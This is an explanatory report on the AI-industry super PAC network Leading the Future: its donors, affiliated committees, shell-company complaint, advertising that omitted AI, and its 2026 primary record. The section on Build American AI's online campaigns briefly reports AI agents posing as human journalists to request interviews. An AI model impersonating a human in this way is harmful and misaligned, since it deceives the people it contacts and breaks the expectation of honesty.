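# Leading the Future super PAC's results in the 2026 midterms

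## What is Leading the Future, who pays for it and what does it want?

Leading the Future is a US political committee that spends money on elections to keep artificial intelligence regulation light and uniform across the country. It started in August 2025 with money from the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Its network, which includes several affiliated committees and a nonprofit, spent about $38 million for or against some 50 candidates in the 2026 midterm elections. Most of its candidates won their primaries. Its spending then fell, and it lost the general election race on which it spent the most.

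### Super PACs, nonprofits and the election calendar

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided that it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Most of the money goes to advertising. Uncoordinated spending to support or oppose a named candidate is called an independent expenditure. Super PACs must report these expenditures and their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* allowed corporations to spend without limit on independent political messages. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by the campaign finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center, counts over $180 million that AI companies, their leaders and their investors gave to super PACs and undisclosed-donor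 groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. That total includes money for both sides of the debate over regulation.

An advocacy nonprofit, called a 501(c)(4) after the section of the tax code, works under looser rules. It can run "issue ads" that name a candidate and praise or attack their record on AI. If the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to file a yearly tax return stating the total it raised, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. It does not have to name its donors, which is why critics call the money "dark".

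In a midterm year voters choose all 435 members of the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. In most states each party first picks its nominee in a primary, and in 2026 the states held these on different dates between March and September. Some states, most of them in the South, add a runoff between the top two candidates when nobody wins a majority. The nominees then met in the general election on 3 November. Many seats are safe, meaning they lean so far towards one party that forecasters rate them solid or likely for it. The dominant party's primary usually decides who wins a safe seat, and far fewer people vote in it than in the general election, so the same amount of advertising can have more effect. A super PAC that backs the winner of that primary usually gets a second win in November. Far fewer races are competitive, meaning forecasters call them toss-ups or rate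 them as only leaning to one party.

### The crypto model

The network copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake, a super PAC backed by crypto companies, spent heavily in the 2024 elections through a parent committee and two affiliates, one for each party. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for the news site The Intercept, describes the approach as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spending on allies and possible allies in both parties. The size of the fund matters even when the money is unspent, because a legislator who sees a colleague lose an election over crypto may avoid the subject. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025), published the day Leading the Future launched, described the group as an heir to that approach.

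Accounts differ on how much Fairshake spent in 2024. Sledge writes of tens of millions of dollars, while CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) gives $200 million; part of the gap may come from whether a count includes the affiliates. CNBC credits the campaign with a major law on stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to a currency) and progress on a second bill that the big crypto firms wanted. It is hard to tell how much credit the campaign deserves, since the same election brought in a president who had courted the industry. Still, it is easy to see why AI investors found the example attractive. In FEC (2026) figures for 2025, Fairshake ranked first among super PACs with $132.8 million, and Leading the Future ranked sixth with $50.3 million.

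Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helped found the rival network Public First, doubted from the start that the crypto industry's model would work for AI. Few voters have a view on how the government should regulate digital tokens, but Carson told NOTUS that AI is a general-purpose technology "that everyone has a view on", so the industry cannot count on public indifference.

### The committees and the people who run them

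Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt lead the network. Vlasto is a Democratic operative who was chief of staff to New York Governor Andrew Cuomo and later Fairshake's chief spokesperson. Moffatt is a Republican who founded the digital strategy firm Targeted Victory and worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign.

Leading the Future, the parent super PAC, collects the large gifts. Its affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, spend in Democratic and Republican contests respectively, so that the network can back friendly candidates in either party. Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, built its *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) from FEC data. The tracker shows no independent expenditures by the parent up to early June 2026, but it shows transfers of $5 million to each affiliate on 15 December 2025 and again on 24 February 2026. Further transfers must have followed, because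 Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a running profile of the network's finances, puts Think Big's spending at $18.7 million and American Mission's at $16.3 million, and each had received only about $10 million by the end of March.

Building the Future, a third spending arm, is a super PAC for candidates who favour data centres. It began advertising in mid-October 2026, and Transformer records $2.51 million in spending, all of it for one Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Transformer also lists a committee named Race for the Future, which had reported no money by the end of March. According to an NPR report republished by the public radio station WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), Leading the Future has also funded a committee that supports the Republican Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, where state AI regulation is in dispute.

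The group's nonprofit is Build American AI, whose executive director is Nathan Leamer. NOTUS reported that it also received $5 million from the parent in 2025. That does not quite fit the parent's own figures, under which it could have spent at most about $11 million that year, including $10 million on the two December transfers. The source of the rest of the nonprofit's money cannot be traced through public records.

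The network's spending can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. When a committee pays such a company, the committee's FEC report names the company but may omit whoever made or placed the advertisements. Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC in May 2026, alleging that the practice breaks the disclosure rules.

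### Donors, pledges and the published totals

Four people gave $75 million, nearly all the money that Leading the Future has reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, each gave $12.5 million on 22 August 2025 and another $12.5 million on 11 February 2026. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. The other donors named in the launch coverage gave far less. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, the investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and the firm of Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission. The filings list Andreessen and Horowitz as individual donors, though news reports often list their firm as a donor.

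The Brockmans gave half of what they were expected to give. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, cites reporting by The New York Times that the super PAC had announced $50 million from the couple, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and had told the newspaper in February that the second half would arrive by the end of March. The second half did not arrive, and in June Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time".

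This gap between money pledged and money received explains much of the confusion over how much the network has. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) and other launch reports put the figure at $100 million. The parent received half that amount in all of 2025. An Inc. magazine article republished by the Center for Political Accountability (2026) updates the count to mid-2026.

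| Figure | As of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | August 2025 | Backing announced at the launch (SiliconANGLE) |
| $125 million | End of 2025 | The network's own figure for all its super PACs and nonprofits (NOTUS) |
| $50.3 million | End of 2025 | The parent's receipts, from its filing (FEC) |
| $75.5 million | 31 March 2026 | The parent's receipts since its founding (Transformer) |
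| Nearly $76 million | Mid-2026 | The same, one quarter later (Center for Political Accountability) |
| $80.8 million | December 2026 | Receipts of three super PACs added together (Citation Needed) |

The $125 million figure is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Outside donors had given the three super PACs about $51 million by the end of 2025, leaving about $74 million unexplained. The network may already have been counting two $25 million gifts due in 2026, one from Andreessen and Horowitz, which arrived in February, and one from the Brockmans, which never arrived. That would leave about $24 million for Build American AI and any other group that keeps its donors private. The network also claimed to have started 2026 with $70 million in cash, but the three super PACs reported only about $50 million between them. Reporters later used the $125 million figure to mean other things. Bloomberg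 Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treats it as the amount the network planned to spend in 2026.

Double counting is a smaller source of error. When the parent passes $5 million to Think Big, both committees report the same dollars as a receipt. Citation Needed's total seems to include one such transfer; without it, the sum is just under $76 million. Adding up every receipt the three committees had reported by March 2026 would give about $96 million, with some $20 million counted twice. Totals of over $140 million also circulate, sometimes described as the amount raised at launch. Disclosed gifts to the federal super PACs come to little more than half of that, so the higher figure could only be reached by including undisclosed nonprofit money or unpaid pledges.

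### OpenAI's account of its own role

Reporters and opponents routinely describe the network as OpenAI's because a third of its disclosed money came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. OpenAI rejects this description. It wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) that it had not given to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". It added that no outside political group represents its views.

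Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* casts some doubt on that statement. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, advised on creating the network, and people in AI policy circles believe he picked Vlasto to help lead it. Neither OpenAI nor the network denied this when Transformer asked. Leamer, the head of Build American AI, texted Transformer in May that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Leamer later added that the "corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto directly. A spokesperson for the network responded that no part of it had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that Lehane was consulted at the start and has no current involvement.

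Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman. The FEC records are consistent with OpenAI's account of the super PACs, but the nonprofit has no public donor list to check it against. The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, called the company's statement a lie. The connection was also unpopular inside OpenAI. Staff pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May, and in July, as Stan notes, some employees promised a joint gift of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC. The Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly a hundredth of what Leading the Future had raised.

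### Preemption of state AI laws

The network's main aim is preemption, meaning a federal AI law that would override state AI laws. Congress has not passed a law comparable to those some states already have. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards, and California and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models.

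Fortune (2025) reported that at the launch Vlasto and Moffatt warned of "a vast force" that wanted to slow the spread of AI and "erect a patchwork of regulation". Their argument is roughly that a developer offers the same model in every state, so any of the fifty legislatures can regulate a national product, and the strictest or most awkward law in effect sets the rule for everyone. On this view, compliance costs rise, American firms lose time, and China gains. A single federal standard would avoid this, and Vlasto told CNBC that Congress should write one soon, while the technology is young. In 2025 Leading the Future and Build American AI put $10 million into a campaign for preemption.

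Opponents answer that there is nothing yet to replace the state laws. Congress twice rejected limits on state AI laws in 2025, with members of both parties opposed. NOTUS calls the network's preferred phrase, "national regulatory framework", an industry euphemism for blocking the states. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, told CNBC that there is bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing". Campaign Legal Center objects to the process as much as to the policy. It argues that the people with the most to gain from weak rules are buying an outsized role in writing them, even though the public is wary of the technology.

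The two networks disagree less when asked directly. Carson, who heads the other side, accepts preemption as a natural part of the constitutional order if Washington produces a comprehensive federal approach. Vlasto denies being against state laws and points to his network's support for the RAISE Act. That support came after Governor Kathy Hochul had secured lighter reporting duties and smaller penalties, and while the network was spending about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had pushed for the stronger version. Build American AI later endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 315, after it had passed and shortly after OpenAI had endorsed it. Transformer interprets these moves as a sign that the network's backers were starting to diverge, since another group with money from Andreessen Horowitz opposed both measures.

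The open question is how strong a federal law must be before it may override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one proposal, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would suspend state laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be the foundation of anything his party did. The midterms did not settle this question, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

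### Public First, the rival network

Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. It has a similar structure, with a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy is for Democratic contests, Defending Our Values is for Republican ones, and Public First is for either. The network backs candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards and opposes preemption without an adequate federal standard.

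Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026, describing the gift as part of its commitment to governance that manages AI's risks in proportion. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reported that the company had barred the use of its gift in federal elections, correcting early coverage that treated it as campaign money, including a Bloomberg Government headline about a pledge to candidates. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither donation could go towards influencing a federal, state or local race. The restriction covers only Anthropic's money, and using that money for public education can leave Public First Action with more of its other funds for campaigns.

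Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, according to filings reported in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). The super PAC may spend the money for or against candidates.

The sources of most of the rest are not public, as with Build American AI. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the group's own total on 30 June, including $20 million from the previous ten days. Anthropic had made only its first donation by then, so about $60 million came from other sources. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, but Carson told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X.

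## How did the network choose races, and what did its advertisements say?

Leading the Future and Public First want different laws, but they mostly stayed out of each other's races. Wieder's June 2026 Los Angeles Times report, *'I got crushed'*, found one big exception, the Manhattan Democratic primary in which Alex Bores ran. Elsewhere, the network could usually pick a friendly candidate and expect little or no AI money on the other side.

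### Safe seats and likely winners

The network looked first for safe seats, especially those the incumbent was leaving. Texas had many of these in 2026 because several members of Congress were retiring and Republicans had redrawn the district map the year before. The Texas Tribune found that American Mission concentrated on these open seats, and that three of its candidates won Republican nominations in crowded fields. Think Big did much the same for Democrats. It backed Melissa Bean and Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois districts where Republicans have little chance, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*.

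The network had reason to spend in a safe seat only if the primary was competitive. In spring 2026 it pledged $1.5 million to support three Republicans: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. Fox News noted that all three districts were reliably Republican but that each candidate had primary opponents, so outside money could decide the nomination.

The network also required candidates to be friendly to AI already, and preferred those who were ahead in their races. President Trump had endorsed Flint and McGowan by the time the network announced its support for them. In a Lubbock-based district in Texas, American Mission stayed out of the first round, in which Tom Sell won 40% of the vote, more than double any rival's share. It then spent about $579,000 on ads and texts for Sell in the opening weeks of the runoff. Candidates' views on AI were easy to check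 because many had put them on their websites. Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, promised to cut regulations so that America would stay ahead of China, and received about $511,000 in advertising.

Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that "the strategy is to elect kindred spirits." Moffatt, one of the network's two leaders, told Fox News that it supports "pro-innovation candidates who understand the need for a national regulatory framework". Backing favourites also produces a good win rate even if the money makes no difference.

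Some choices had more to do with relationships in Washington. The network spent $1.11 million supporting Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, and $259,000 supporting Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-wrote the June draft on suspending state AI laws. It also pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, a move meant to improve its standing with the White House, according to Popular Information.

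The network needs allies in both parties because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which neither party can usually supply alone. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Leading the Future had given Think Big and American Mission $20 million each by the start of November. Support for the two parties was less even, because about $8 million of Think Big's spending went on attacking Bores. That left roughly $10.5 million for helping Democrats, compared with American Mission's $16.3 million.

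Bores was the main candidate the network set out to defeat. Molly White, a technology industry researcher, doubted that one junior member of Congress would have much effect on AI law. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR report, White argued that the spending was a message to other candidates and that whichever side won would use the result as a threat.

### What $747,000 bought in Texas

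A few hundred thousand dollars has much more influence in an open primary than in a competitive general election. Fewer people vote in primaries, and because the candidates all belong to the same party, voters cannot choose by party label. Many of the names are also new to them. Candidates must raise money in limited amounts from each donor, while a super PAC can pay for a whole advertising campaign from one cheque. In the general election, most voters already have a party preference, and the national parties and their allied super PACs spend so much that the same sum would make little difference.

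One example is Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer who ran for the Republican nomination in Texas's 10th District, where Representative Michael McCaul was retiring. American Mission began advertising for Gober in late 2025 with one of the network's first two candidate ads, as Gold reported for CNN in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. By late February it had spent about $747,000 supporting him, more than it had spent on any other congressional candidate in Texas. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, put the cost of airing one of these ads at about $372,000. By its count, American Mission paid for nearly half of all advertising for Gober during the primary.

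The $747,000 comes from FEC reports, which can include mail and text messages, while AdImpact's share covers television, radio and digital advertising. Depending on how much of the $747,000 AdImpact included, all the advertising for Gober cost between about $800,000 and $1.6 million. Either way, a committee that few voters in the district can have heard of came close to matching what the campaign and all its other allies spent on ads. Its share of airtime was probably smaller than its share of spending, because federal law entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to a station's lowest rates shortly before an election. Gober won the nomination, and the whole effort cost less than a tenth of what the network spent against Bores.

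Gober had other advantages, since he had been chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC and had worked with Senator Ted Cruz. It is also hard to isolate the ads' effect in Montana, where Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary by 30 points after the network advertised for Flint. "I got crushed," Olszewski told Wieder, who reported that the ads cost $877,000, though a later count put the figure at $590,000. Flint also had Trump's endorsement, so the ads were not the only reason for the wide margin. Still, Wieder found that in some races the AI groups had spent more than the candidates they supported.

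### Advertisements that left out AI

Most of the network's ads were about what each party's primary voters already cared about. Koltai, who analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, compared two of them. American Mission told Republicans in Texas that Gober was a "MAGA warrior", while Think Big told Democrats in Utah that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". Neither ad mentioned AI, and the same parent committee funded both.

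The AI groups' early ads were often about health care and immigration, according to Political Bytes (2026), which summarized NBC News reporting. When the network's ads mentioned technology, they usually did so in phrases such as "American innovation".

| Candidate | What the network's ad was about | Did it name AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober, Republican, Texas | Loyalty to Trump; technology investment to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune) | No |
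| Jessica Steinmann, Republican, Texas | "American innovation", law enforcement, the cost of living (The Texas Tribune) | No |
| Ben McAdams, Democrat, Utah | Opposition to MAGA (Koltai) | No |
| Val Hoyle, Democrat, Oregon | Drug companies and local jobs (Wieder) | Not in the lines quoted |
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York (opposed) | State AI regulation, in the first ad (Gold) | Yes |

The ads covered common subjects. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) found that over 70% of broadcast ads for Republican congressional candidates mentioned the president, as did about half of those for Democrats. An American Mission ad praising a Trump conservative would have been like most other congressional ads in mentioning him.

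Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, had already used this approach. In 2024 it attacked Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, in ads that called her a "bully" and a "con" and never mentioned cryptocurrency, according to a New Yorker article republished by Coinlive. Porter finished third. In 2026 the committees of Public First, the rival AI network, supported a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with ads that took opposite positions on Trump, and Koltai found no mention of AI in those ads either.

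The network explains this by saying that people do not yet vote on AI. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that the debate was still in its infancy and would develop over future elections, Political Bytes reported. The explanation is partly reasonable, since campaigns normally talk about what moves voters. But voters did have opinions about AI, mostly unfavourable to the network's side. A Heatmap News poll cited by Common Dreams found that Americans opposed data centres by 71% to 21%. An ad openly saying that AI investors wanted a candidate elected could have lost that candidate votes.

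Critics regard the omission as deceptive. Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, quoted in Common Dreams, argued that a group with an unpopular cause will raise "pretextual" complaints about its enemies and keep quiet about its real interest. The Nation (2026) also objected to the committees' names, which give no hint of the industry behind them.

The strongest form of the objection is that voters heard a case for the candidate but not the sponsor's reason for making it, which is a problem even if the ads contained no false statements. A viewer in Gober's district could see that a group called American Mission had paid for the ad, and could look up its donors and read Gober's website, but few people do this.

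Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that candidates usually notice who spends money on their behalf, and legislators may fear angering an industry that will probably spend again. The network could therefore gain influence over AI policy even with advertisements about Trump or drug prices.

### The complaint about shell companies

Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC on 5 May 2026 about who made the ads. Its *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* says that Think Big reported paying 96.8% of its disbursements, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants, and that American Mission reported paying 94.4%, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were founded on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on ads. Their official addresses are mail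 centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

Political committees must report whom they pay and for what. A committee can hire a consultant who hires others, but Campaign Legal Center says it cannot use a shell company to conceal the firms that do the work. The group argues in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) that neither Lantern nor Summit Ridge appears to be a genuine vendor dealing at arm's length with its super PAC. Its evidence is circumstantial. The companies were new and had no public profile, and each supposedly supplied a very wide range of services to a single client.

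Campaign Legal Center suggests two motives. Established firms may not have wanted people to know they worked for opponents of AI regulation. They may also have worried about working for a client that supports both parties, since politicians press consultants to serve only one. Both are guesses, though the second would explain why the network used a separate company for each party.

The network does not appear to have publicly answered the complaint. Bot Mutiny reported that it did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment in October. The FEC does not appear to have published a ruling either, but it keeps enforcement cases confidential until it closes them.

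### Build American AI's online campaigns

The network did talk openly about AI through its nonprofit, Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described how the group began in autumn 2025 by sponsoring issue ads for federal rather than state regulation. It later advertised a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* traced most of that list to sign-up ads on Google and Meta, which had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by early March, or about a dollar a name. Clicking on an ad takes much less commitment than "grassroots" implies.

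The campaign also included social media posts that did not disclose who was funding them. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was paying influencers, first to praise the American AI industry and then to present Chinese AI as a threat. Marketing agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) noted that the agencies had sought "left-of-center" influencers followed by left-leaning women interested in family and lifestyle.

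A week earlier, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, had found that Build American AI was paying a contractor linked to a news site where AI agents posed as human journalists and asked people for interviews. Leading the Future replied that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had dismissed the vendor, according to Obsolete, a publication on the AI industry. Lorenz and Johnston later connected the nonprofit to two X accounts that appeared to take opposite sides on AI. One, @JonathanDoomer, pretended to oppose AI and posted pro-China views and memes encouraging violence to stop the technology. Build American AI said in a statement that did not deny a connection that the accounts were not a "core part" of its strategy.

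By late August the nonprofit had about $50 million. It next planned to spend millions of dollars defending data centres in battleground states, starting with Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

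## How did its candidates do in the primaries?

Leading the Future's candidates won nearly all of their primaries. CNBC reported on 9 July that of the 28 candidates the network had backed, 25 had won, one (Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois) had lost, and two had not yet faced voters. The count excludes Alex Bores, whom the network opposed and who lost in Manhattan.

The list had grown to 35 by the end of the season in September, and nine of those candidates had primaries after CNBC's count. Harriet Hageman won the Republican nomination for a Senate seat in Wyoming. Greg Stanton and Dan Koh won Democratic House nominations in Arizona and Massachusetts. Amanda McKinney came first in Washington, where the top two candidates of any party go on to November. The network's candidates therefore succeeded in at least 29 of 35 primaries. The other five late contests involved two House incumbents, Jared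 Moskowitz and Marilyn Strickland, and three candidates new to Congress, Jay Feely, Johnny Garrett and Jeremy Moss. A long run of late defeats is unlikely, since White's *Election results* scored the primary spending of AI and crypto super PACs together across 88 seats as successful in 80, unsuccessful in four and mixed in four.

The record looks about as good when measured in dollars. The network spent about $19.2 million supporting candidates in primaries, according to Sledge's figures from FEC records, and the $1.43 million for Jackson was 7% of that. Across all groups, 54% of outside money in the 2026 primaries backed the eventual nominee, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, which is based on FEC filings. The network split its primary support fairly evenly, with about $10.2 million for Republicans and $9.1 million for Democrats. Most of the Republican tilt in its final totals came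 from the general election. Excluding the Manhattan race, the network spent roughly twice as much on primaries as Public First did.

The table lists every candidate the network spent more than $650,000 supporting in a primary, using Sledge's figures. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* gives higher sums for Andy Barr ($883,000) and Julia Letlow ($1.2 million) because it includes the general election.

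| Candidate | Seat | Spent in the primary | Result | Position before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois 2nd | $1.43 million | Lost | Former holder of the seat, with a fraud conviction |
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois 8th | $1.14 million | Won | Former member of Congress |
| Ben McAdams (D) | Utah 1st | $1.13 million | Won | Former member of Congress |
| Ritchie Torres (D) | New York 15th | $1.11 million | Won | Incumbent |
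| Jim Kingston (R) | Georgia 1st | $960,000 | Won | No Trump endorsement when the network stepped in |
| Amanda McKinney (R) | Washington 4th | $779,000 | Came first, advanced | Trump-endorsed |
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas 10th | $747,000 | Won | Lawyer with ties to Elon Musk and Ted Cruz |
| Dan Koh (D) | Massachusetts 6th | $705,000 | Won | Best-funded candidate, endorsed by Joe Biden |
| Clay Fuller (R) | Georgia 14th | $687,000 | Won | Trump-endorsed, in a special election |
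| Andy Barr (R) | Kentucky Senate | $676,000 | Won | Sitting House member |
| Julia Letlow (R) | Louisiana Senate | $667,000 | Won | Sitting House member, Trump-endorsed |

### Texas and North Carolina

The primaries began on 3 March, and the network's candidates won all three of its races that were decided that night. Gober and Jessica Steinmann won Republican nominations in Texas, and Laurie Buckhout won one in North Carolina. The network supported each with about $500,000 or more. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described all three as almost certain to enter the next Congress because their districts were Republican. That was optimistic for a midterm year with a Republican president. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest November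 races lost.

The three winners needed the help to different degrees. Trump had endorsed Steinmann, and Buckhout had been the Republican nominee for the same seat in 2024, so the party's voters already knew her. Among the Texas races, the money is most likely to have made a difference in Gober's, because American Mission paid for nearly half of his advertising.

Two more of the network's Texas Republicans, Tom Sell and Jace Yarbrough, went to runoffs in late May. Both must have won, since CNBC counted Jackson as the only loser. Sell had led the first round easily, so the network's spending on his runoff probably made little difference.

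The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission accounted for more than three quarters of AI-related super PAC spending in Texas congressional races up to mid-March. Public First's committees did less well on 3 March. Three of their Texas candidates went to runoffs. In North Carolina, they spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, who beat Nida Allam by only about 1,000 votes and kept her seat. Almost any large expenditure could have decided a race that close. None of the Leading the Future network's primary wins is known to have been nearly as close.

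### Illinois: one win and one loss

The network's only known primary defeat was in Illinois, which voted on 17 March. Ellis (2026) pointed out in *Stratton, Bean Win; Jackson, Jr. Loses* that Illinois was the first state of the season where a candidate could win with a plurality, which means more votes than anyone else, even if that is well under half. In Texas, without a majority winner, the top two would have gone to a runoff.

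Think Big backed two former members of Congress who were trying to return in open, safely Democratic seats. It spent about $1.14 million on Bean in the 8th District. Fox News said Bean beat several "far-left" opponents. A plurality rule helps a candidate in that position because her opponents can split the progressive vote and have no runoff in which to unite behind one person. Under the same rule, a modest gain from advertising may be enough to win a crowded race. Bean's win is therefore one in which the money could plausibly have mattered, although she also had the advantage of having served in Congress.

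Jackson had a better claim to the 2nd District on paper. He represented it from 1995 to 2012 and shares a name with his father, the civil rights leader. But he also spent 23 months in prison for using $750,000 of campaign money on personal expenses. Ballotpedia's *Illinois' 2nd Congressional District election, 2026 (March 17 Democratic primary)* shows that his new campaign had raised about $288,000 by late February, while Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner, had raised nearly $2 million. Think Big's $1.43 million was about five times what Jackson had raised himself.

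Despite Think Big's spending, Jackson lost to Miller by 28.8% to 40.5%, a margin of about 9,000 votes. The group had spent roughly $64 for every vote Jackson received.

Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, spent about $1 million on advertising against Jackson, according to the Associated Press report *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026). This makes the race look like a smaller version of the Manhattan contest, with the rival network winning. The sum is uncertain, however, because Transformer's page on the race shows no money opposing Jackson, although its tracker records such spending in other districts. PaidForPolitics found that Public First's committees spent $1.4 million against candidates over the whole election cycle, so the Associated Press figure is possible.

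Even at $1 million, the attack on Jackson was much smaller than the $4.4 million that another super PAC, Affordable Chicago Now, spent supporting Miller, according to Chicago Tribune reporting quoted by Capitol Fax, an Illinois politics site. Heartland Signal's *Donna Miller projected to win Illinois 2nd District seat* (2026) attributed that money to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, also spent about $800,000 attacking Robert Peters, a progressive state senator. Peters finished third with 12%, but he may never have been a serious threat. Axios' *David Hogg's PAC leaves some Dem campaigns fuming* (2026) noted that polls in July and December had put his support in single digits.

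The result is therefore weak evidence of which AI network was more persuasive. Jackson had a criminal record and very little money of his own, and he faced a well-funded opponent with three times his outside support. Think Big could not fix these problems with advertisements.

The Associated Press wrote in a headline that the AI and crypto industries had "mostly lost" in Illinois, but most of that loss was crypto's. Fairshake spent more than $10 million opposing Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, who still won the Democratic nomination for the Senate. It also spent nearly $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford, a state legislator who had supported regulating both AI and crypto, and Ford won too. Think Big's two races accounted for only about an eighth of the nearly $20 million the industries spent in the state. But crypto's defeats showed that the model the network had copied could fail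 badly against candidates with strong local support.

### Spring: Georgia, the Senate and the June primaries

American Mission reported three payments supporting Clay Fuller between 20 and 31 March, totaling $687,000 according to Transformer's records. Fuller was running in a special election for Georgia's 14th District, the seat Marjorie Taylor Greene had given up in January, although Sledge's figures group the race with the primaries. Fuller won with Trump's endorsement in one of the most Republican districts in the country.

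The network took a bigger chance on Jim Kingston in Georgia's 1st District than on Aaron Flint in Montana or Chris McGowan in Iowa. Unlike them, Kingston did not have Trump's endorsement, the one that matters most in a Republican primary, when the network pledged its support. The network spent $960,000 on Kingston, more than on any other Republican in a primary, compared with $590,000 on Flint and $103,000 on McGowan. All three won. Because Kingston started without Trump's endorsement, the network's money probably had more chance of influencing his race than the other two. He did have a familiar name, since his father, Jack Kingston, had represented the district for two decades.

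American Mission also planned to spend $2 million on Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, including $1.5 million right away, according to a Fox News story carried by the radio station WFMD. By Sledge's count, it spent about $1.43 million on the three primaries: $667,000 for Letlow in Louisiana, $473,000 for Kevin Hern in Oklahoma and $286,000 for Kurt Alme in Montana. All three became the Republican nominees.

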